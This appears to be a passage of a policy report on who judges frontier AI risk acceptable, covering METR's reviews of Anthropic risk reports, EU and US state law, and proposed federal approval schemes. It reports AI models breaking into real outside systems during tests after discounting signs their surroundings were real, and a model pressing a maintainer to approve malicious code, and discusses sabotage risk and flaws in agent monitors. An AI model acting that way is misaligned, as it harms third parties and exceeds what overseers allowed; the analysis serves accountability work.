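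Anthropic controlled the scope of the study too. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It therefore has something to lose by annoying the companies it assesses, as the Gujarat auditors did when they depended on factories for fees. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

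### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator, made as it prepared to sell shares to the public, show its position changing within about two weeks. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. That version also included a new warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

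The warning of 2 November came three days before METR published its findings, so the publication can't have prompted it. Anthropic may already have known what METR would conclude, since it had the right to redact the text before publication. It also had its own data, and nobody outside the company can tell how much METR's findings and that data each contributed to the warning.

Counting expected progress is a sensible precaution, because test scores show faster progress only after the research that produced it is over, and a company that waited for them would act late. Outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it, but METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish. Zinner notes that the filing does not say which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

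Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to pause. Its policy's plans for this stage include keeping records of all critical development work and using AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests for misalignment, and its risk reports are to describe progress on all these plans. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications and that further reports would follow.

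### Earlier reviews of risk reports

The first review in the series was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts. METR thought its methods at the time would be unreliable if a developer tried to game the review.

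METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, was fairly favourable. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. It reviewed a February version and a March version of the report, and expected Anthropic to update its public report to match the March version.

In May 2026, METR (2026) was much more critical of what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research, and thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster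 when it had made them 19% slower. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

That objection held up well. Six months later, METR reported a large speed-up without full automation, this time working from internal data on the pace of progress instead of a survey summary.

Other reviews were narrower. METR (2026) had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. METR let Anthropic edit the summary, then approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different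 terms in future because Anthropic had since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

### When test systems were not sealed off

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to attack computers set up for the test. They assume the model can't reach anyone else's computers, but in 2026 that assumption proved wrong several times.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests, and it examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

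Isolation was the main safeguard in these tests. The model's own judgement was a possible second one, since a cautious model might detect that it had reached a real company and stop. But the second safeguard depended on the first, because the model had been told that everything was simulated. That instruction was harmless while the isolation held, but once the isolation failed, it gave the model a reason to continue. An assessor who multiplied the chance of a configuration error by the chance of a reckless model, as if the two were unrelated, would have underestimated the risk.

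Other developers made the same or similar mistakes. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. METR investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after which OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules.

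Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". AI/TLDR (2026) reports that Anthropic cited cybersecurity test incidents and presented the change as an adjustment for uncertainty. Anthropic's report also disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. According to a security writer's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had failed to notice the gap for eleven months. It then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, also to no higher than "low".

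Outsiders can find weaknesses of this kind before they cause an accident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version that existed up to 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected live systems, though METR had not verified this. A reviewer can test whether a monitor raises an alarm, or whether a test computer can reach the internet, without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

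### Late changes and alleged breaches

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under that standard. The new wording no longer required protection against insiders with access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticised this as a quiet weakening. Anthropic recorded the change in its public log and maintained that such insiders fell outside what this level of security should cover.

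In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. The group argued that a model at that level needed safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI's reading may be right, but because it wrote the framework, it could settle the ambiguity in its own favour, and no outsider had the authority to choose the stricter reading.

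In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international safety commitment because it had published safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after first making the model available. Google said that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

Critics have also attacked Anthropic for dropping its original promise to pause. The blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes that promise as the only commitment that truly bound the company. Anthropic responds with its argument against pausing unilaterally. A company that rewrites a rule before the rule applies has not broken it, so counting breaches would miss both this case and the security change of May 2025.

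### Documents and conduct

Most AI companies' safety frameworks have scored poorly in independent ratings. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in older industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, largely because almost no framework set a numerical risk tolerance or named the capability at which development would pause.

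Those scores rate only documents, and a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take great care and publish little. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, also assesses conduct in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), for which a panel of experts considers evidence such as safety test results, whistleblowing policies and companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control far more powerful AI. However, the panel relied mostly on what companies had chosen to reveal. Both ratings predate the frameworks that Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted in 2026.

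Rating a company's conduct would require comparing what it promised with what it did for each model. METR came close to this by comparing the private and public versions of the August report, but only for one threshold at one company.

### Who lets reviewers in

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all voluntarily worked with METR on pilot risk assessments. The most detailed public record concerns Anthropic, and one organisation produced most of it. These few reviews aren't enough to estimate an error rate for the industry. They overlap in subject and staff, and METR's two harshest verdicts concern automated research, where evidence is unusually hard to interpret.

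Anthropic is probably not typical. It may have invited more scrutiny because it was more confident in its work, in which case other companies' judgements could be worse. It also looks worse than a company that publishes nothing, because outsiders can dispute only what they can read. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought slightly better of the company after reading its August report, despite the mistakes it revealed, presuming that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

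Risk judgements about unreleased models are the hardest to count. The August report covered an internal model more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic had no plans to release. Without that report, few people outside the company would have known that it had accepted a risk.

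## How far does AI law take the decision away from the developer?

AI law mostly leaves developers to decide whether their own residual risk is acceptable. Developers must increasingly write down their criteria, keep to them and show others their reasoning. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But neither EU law nor the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require an outsider to approve a frontier model before release. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but the auditor will check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the thresholds are strict enough.

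| Law | Who sets the criterion | Who estimates the risk | Who accepts it | Who may overrule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, within general rules | The provider | Usually the provider | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | The developer | The developer, usually with outside testers | The developer | The European Commission |
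| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | The developer | Nobody, but the state can seek penalties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer | Nobody, but an auditor reports and the state can seek penalties |

### "Judged to be acceptable"

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. The current text of Article 9(5), in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires that the residual risk from each hazard, as well as the system's overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The wording comes from ISO 14971, the medical device standard. The clause does not specify who makes this judgement or what level of risk is acceptable.

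The decision usually stays with the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems use "internal control", which means they check their own quality system and technical documents, sign a declaration that the system complies, and put it on sale. A notified body, which is an outside assessor, takes part for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, if the provider hasn't fully applied recognised standards. When AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as an insulin pump, the body that assesses the product also checks the AI requirements.

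Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. In tests, it wrongly screens out 12% of qualified applicants over 50 and 8% of younger ones. After retraining, the figure for older applicants falls to 9%. The company must decide whether the remaining one-point gap is acceptable, and nobody outside the company has to agree before the sale. Article 9 requires the company to test against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that the company itself defines beforehand.

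National authorities can later order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, but many governments were slow to prepare for this. According to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for AI supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

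### What would make a risk acceptable

The Commission's original draft of the Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", taking into account the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and argued that it would produce neither proportionate regulation nor trustworthy AI. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which considered what was reasonable and weighed costs against benefits. They also thought the amendments were more open about how judgments of acceptable risk depend on values and context.

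Suppose 100,000 qualified people over 50 apply through the hiring software each year, so the one-point gap denies 1,000 of them a fair chance. Better training data would halve the gap for €5 million a year, or €10,000 for each of the 500 people spared. A provider that had to reduce risk as far as possible would have to buy the data. Under a reasonableness test, the provider could argue that the price is too high, and a rejected applicant could argue that it isn't.

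The final Article 9 contains elements of both approaches. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", which favours buying the data. But the article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information, so the provider could argue that it needn't buy the data. Read literally, that limit also exempts serious risks that the provider can't reasonably reduce from the acceptability test. A regulator might well reject that reading, because it would be strange to exempt the worst risks.

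A later article, *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, also interprets "acceptable residual risk" through reasonableness, and connects it to proportionality and to the British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. This interpretation makes the clause easier to apply, but the provider still decides first. It would mainly give a regulator or court a question to ask afterwards, much like the one the ICO asked about Snap's DPIA.

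Fraser and Bello y Villarino's other proposal would do more to change who decides. They argue that judgements of acceptability need civic legitimacy, which would come from detailed guidance or involvement by regulators and meaningful input from the people affected. For example, a regulator could consult older jobseekers and publish the largest gap it would tolerate in hiring software. The provider would still measure the gap, but against a limit set by the regulator.

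### The code of practice for frontier models

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the code's safety chapter (the text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). A developer that doesn't sign the code must show that it complies with the Act by other means.

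The developer first divides each systemic risk into tiers defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method keeps the risk acceptable.

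Next, the developer estimates the probability and severity of harm, though a label such as "moderate" is enough. It must also add a safety margin in case its tests missed some of the model's abilities, the model improves later, or people get round the safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate", but the chapter doesn't give a size, so the developer chooses the margin as well as the tier. Suppose it sets a tier at solving 50 out of 100 hacking tasks, and its model solves 44. The developer must treat the model as having reached the tier if the margin is ten tasks, but not if it is five.

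If the developer judges every systemic risk acceptable, it may proceed. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. As CSET pointed out, the developer must fix its criteria in advance, but it can confirm its framework as little as two weeks before the model goes on the market.

Independent outside experts must also test the model, with two exceptions. Under one, a developer can skip this testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, judged by benchmark scores and the ways it could cause harm. Any model already on the market when the code appeared can serve as the comparison if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exception should rarely cover a new frontier model, because developers usually release new frontier models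 because they are more capable than earlier ones.

The other exception could matter more. It lets a developer proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find qualified ones. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations have the skills to do these evaluations, so a developer could often use the exception in good faith. Even when outside evaluators take part, they supply evidence, and the developer still decides whether to accept the risk.

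Under the code, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives much more information than the public. Developers must send it an almost unredacted report that justifies their decision and states what would invalidate that justification. The report must also compare the model's risks with and without safeguards, a comparison that the EDPB's privacy template omits.

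But the report is not an application for permission to release the model. The developer must submit it by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has received an interim version and thinks the developer is acting in good faith.

### The Commission's power to overrule

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can therefore reject a developer's criteria as well as punish the developer for breaking them. For example, if it thought a tier defined by solving 50 hacking tasks was far too lenient, it could find that the developer had failed to mitigate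 the risk, even if the developer had followed its own framework exactly.

It has used only the mildest of these powers so far. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency (TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026)).

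Ten days later, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told developers to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By early December the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine, restriction or recall under these powers.

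The Commission can overrule only what it knows about. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, then complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, but that period starts only when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement.

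The AI Office also needs people who can find the flaws in a developer's argument. When the code came out, the experts who had led the work on its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to pay technical specialists much more. Since then, the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

### Published frameworks in California and New York

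California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from 1 January 2027. Both laws let the developer set the thresholds for identifying catastrophic risks. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the New York wording, which refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify such risks.

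An earlier version of New York's law would have taken more of the decision away from developers. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have applied that test even if the company's own framework allowed deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul objected to broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law close to California's. The final law also lacks the original bill's requirement to hire outside auditors, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains.

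Developers in both states must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a "self-described policy commitment", because the developer decides what role, if any, outsiders have. New York could become stricter if its Department of Financial Services used its broad rulemaking power on the thresholds themselves.

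### What the Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework, comply with it, and hire a third party every year to "perform an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

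An auditor could check adherence, meaning whether the company did what its framework says, and adequacy, meaning whether the framework would keep the risk low enough if followed. The EU code uses the same terms and requires an assessment of both at least once a year, but developers do the assessment themselves.

The Illinois clause has auditors check adherence. The section they check against requires a framework that describes how the company defines its thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether to deploy a model. It doesn't set the thresholds, so an auditor checking compliance with it has no legal standard for calling one too high. Law firms read the clause similarly. Akerman describes the audit as a check on whether developers are "actually adhering to their stated protocols", and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists substantial compliance,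 internal controls and material deviations among the things the auditor covers.

Suppose two companies use the same 100 laboratory problems to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and independent biologists think the danger begins at about 50 correct answers.

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold for extra safeguards | 80 | 40 |
| The model's score | 70 | 45 |
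| What the framework then requires | Nothing extra | Five safeguards before release |
| What the company does | Releases the model | Releases it with four, and adds the fifth two weeks later |
| Adherence | Pass | Deviation |
| Adequacy, on the biologists' view | Fail | Probably a pass |

Company A would do well in the audit even though its model is more dangerous than Company B's and has no extra protection. Company B could face a penalty for breaking a stricter promise. The audit therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. It also does little to hold companies to vague promises, such as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

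A company may also change its promise. Under the Illinois law it must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, so Company B could raise its threshold to 50, release the model the next day and justify the change a few weeks later. If the framework allowed such a change, the auditor could describe what happened but would have no obvious breach to report.

Some parts of the section bring the auditor closer to judging whether mitigations are adequate. The framework must cover how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deployment, so an auditor can ask whether the review took place and who took part, though the company still makes the judgement. More usefully, the section prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announced that its safeguards stop nearly all attacks when its own tests showed 60%, the auditor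 could report that as a violation. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it wouldn't cover most claims that are honest but too optimistic.

Checking whether developers follow their own frameworks is still worthwhile. METR found a gap between Anthropic's private and public accounts of its research speed-up only because Anthropic let it read both. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to the unredacted versions of published documents, and a company couldn't drop the audit when it became inconvenient. In a dispute like the one between OpenAI and the Midas Project over an ambiguous safeguard rule, the auditor would have to judge what the framework required.

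The auditor's independence is better protected than a typical Gujarat auditor's was before the reform, but not completely. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have access to technical expertise in frontier model safety (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Yet the company chooses and pays the auditor, can replace it the following year, and can forbid it to take notes or remove documents. The public and the state both receive a redacted report.

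### What a breach costs

In Illinois, a bad audit doesn't stop a release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a company's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and breaking its own framework counts as a violation. From January 2027, no large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but the company doesn't have to show that its models are safe.

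In the earlier example of a developer tempted to underreport a risk, honest reporting was the more profitable choice only if the penalty exceeded $850 million. The maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation is less than 1% of that. An EU fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would reach $850 million only for a company with turnover above about $28 billion. Losing access to the European market could cost far more than a fine, so the Commission's power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent, if developers believe the Commission would use it.

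## What would outside sign-off on capability thresholds look like?

An outsider could sign off on a developer's capability threshold, on the finding that a model is below it, or on the safeguards for a model above it. Company A in the Illinois example had set its threshold too high, so an outsider who only confirmed its model's score would have let the release go ahead. Several bills in the US Congress would require or allow some form of sign-off, but none is law.

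Current promises fall well short of outside sign-off. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", but the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. A company could keep that promise and still release a model that tested badly.

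Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, but they are among six companies that have promised the White House they will hire an external auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that this pledge is also voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards, so an auditor could start work before there are any standards to check against.

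Stronger designs divide the four tasks in different ways.

| Design | Who sets the criterion | Who estimates the risk | Who accepts it | If the outsider disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government risk limit | Government | Developer | Developer | The limit alone doesn't settle the dispute |
| Approval before release | Usually government | Developer and outside testers | Government | The developer waits |
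| Safety case | Regulator | Developer | Developer, then regulator | The developer improves its case or stops |
| Licensed private verifier | Government or developer | Developer and verifier | Developer | The verifier reports to government, which may intervene |
| Signatures that rise with the risk | Government | Project staff | A more senior person for a higher risk | The more senior person decides |

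### From a risk limit to a test score

A government could set a limit on tolerable risk and leave developers to work out which capabilities would create more risk than that. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies define such a limit, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. They consider risk limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. Although their advice is for companies, they think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit.

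Suppose a government allows a model to add no more than 10 expected deaths a year through biological attacks. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people on average, the model may cause at most one such attack every 1,000 years. Suppose 20 people a year would try to use the model for an attack, and its safeguards would stop 90% of them. Two people a year would get its help, so each may have at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of success.

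To turn that chance into a test score, the developer needs a theory of how the model helps. Suppose an attacker must complete five difficult steps and could complete none of them without the model. With the model, the attacker completes each step with probability q, the model's score on a test of such steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is q⁵, which reaches 1 in 2,000 when q is about 22%. Without safeguards, all 20 people would get help, and the limit on q would be about 14%. The developer could therefore require these safeguards once a model scores 14%, and hold back any model that scores 22% until it has better safeguards.

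| Assumption changed | Highest score allowed with safeguards |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| 200 people try, not 20 | 14% |
| Safeguards stop 99%, not 90% | 35% |
| Three difficult steps, not five | 8% |
| Anyone who completes one step completes them all | 0.05% |

A tenfold error in the number of attackers changes the threshold by less than tenfold. The weakest part of the estimate is the conversion from test score to real-world success. If one skill gets an attacker through every step, the chance of success is q instead of q⁵, and the threshold falls to 0.05%, or one correct answer in 2,000. A test with a few hundred questions couldn't measure a rate that low.

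Self-grading also returns when developers estimate how well their own safeguards work. A developer that claims its safeguards stop 99% of attackers can release a model that scores 30%. If they really stop 90%, the expected toll is about 49 deaths a year, nearly five times the government's limit. Both sides could accept that limit and still disagree about the 99%, so the regulator would also have to approve the calculation or set its doubtful inputs by rule. For example, it could credit safeguards only with the success rate they achieved against outside testers.

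*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) usefully recommends that a risk threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Evaluators could probably agree on whether a model scored 22% on a test, but not yet on whether it would cause 10 expected deaths.

Campos and colleagues' argument implies that a threshold of 22% already has a tolerable number of deaths built into it. Publishing that number may strike people as callous or falsely precise, but it would let others dispute it.

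### Approval before release

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills in Congress would let the government block the release of dangerous models. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

A fourth proposal came from a developer, Anthropic, which had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress. Politico published the bill in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

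| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who decides on release | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve it | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The developer, if the model meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary doesn't block it | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
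| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer, unless the government blocks it | Representative Lori Trahan's revision of a July bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | The developer, unless the government persuades a court to block it | Leaked in October, with changes promised |

The proposals differ most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests suggest a 30% chance that a new model could disable a national power grid. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval until the developer produced better evidence. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would have to find that the model failed to meet a standard or was unacceptably dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and a 30% chance that the model has this ability might not be enough. Test results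 for frontier models are often unclear, so the burden of proof could matter more than the wording of the safety standard.

The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally. This matters for thresholds on automated AI research, which a model could cross without going on sale. CAISI, a government centre for AI standards, could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. The sponsors had published an outline two weeks earlier, in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

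The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would keep more control over the criterion. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the July version had sponsors from both parties, but the Republican who led it, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revision. The July version allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). At the maximum, a single violation would have to last more than two years to reach the $850 million needed to deter underreporting in the earlier example.

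Groups outside Congress also support binding limits. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group ARI (2026) and other organisations asked that "the government, not AI companies" set enforceable standards and that Congress leave states free to go further. A Senate draft reported that month would have let the government block unsafe models but overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

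The strongest objection to government approval is that officials could abuse it, and recent US practice makes this a practical concern. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the US government already approves releases without a law establishing that power. An executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

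The government has not published its framework for these decisions. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly favour a company in which he had invested, or demand changes to a model's answers about politics. It accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure, let companies appeal to the courts, and perhaps give itself the power to override the decision. These safeguards would make abuse harder, and are also a reason to prefer a statute with published criteria to the present arrangement, in which the approver sets the criteria and accepts the risk out of public view.

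### A safety case before a regulator

In nuclear licensing, the operator has to argue in a safety case that its plant is safe, and the regulator decides whether the argument is good enough. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation can make the operator stop at agreed points, such as before it loads fuel, until the regulator gives permission. If the regulator is not satisfied, the operator must improve the plant or the safety case before it continues.

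The regulator also sets numerical targets for judging the case. Its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) covers accidents that would kill 100 or more people. The chance of such an accident at a new site should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and inspectors need not seek further improvements once it is below 1 in 10 million a year. Between those levels, the operator must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Using two levels avoids the problem of a single limit, which gives a developer little reason to reduce risk further after meeting it.

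An AI regulator could grant permission in similar stages. A developer might first get permission to use a model internally, then to offer it to a few hundred trusted users, and finally to release it generally. Before each stage, the developer would predict what would happen. If it predicted that users would get past its safeguards once a month and they did so every day, it would have to revise its case before the next stage. The first permission would still have to be based on tests alone, and internal use is dangerous if the main concern is a model that sabotages research.

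The usual objection is that AI developers lack the data that nuclear engineers have on how often parts fail. A safety case can at least make that gap visible, because it has to link each claim to its evidence. For example, the claim that a model won't help attackers might depend on a filter that was tested against 50 known attacks, and on a guess that new attacks will resemble those. A regulator that demanded nuclear standards of evidence would probably ban frontier models, while one that accepted the best argument available might approve anything. Someone would have to decide how strong the case must be, which would set the level of acceptable risk almost as directly as choosing a number.

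A safety case can also give false reassurance. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, and QinetiQ had signed it off as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work. An AI regulator could guard against this by paying a second team to argue that the model is unsafe. That team would need the same access as the developer's own staff, or it could only criticise the written safety case.

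### Licensed private verifiers

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would have private organisations test models under government supervision. In the July version of FRONTIER, the duty to hire a licensed verifier applied only to developers with about $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. That was roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

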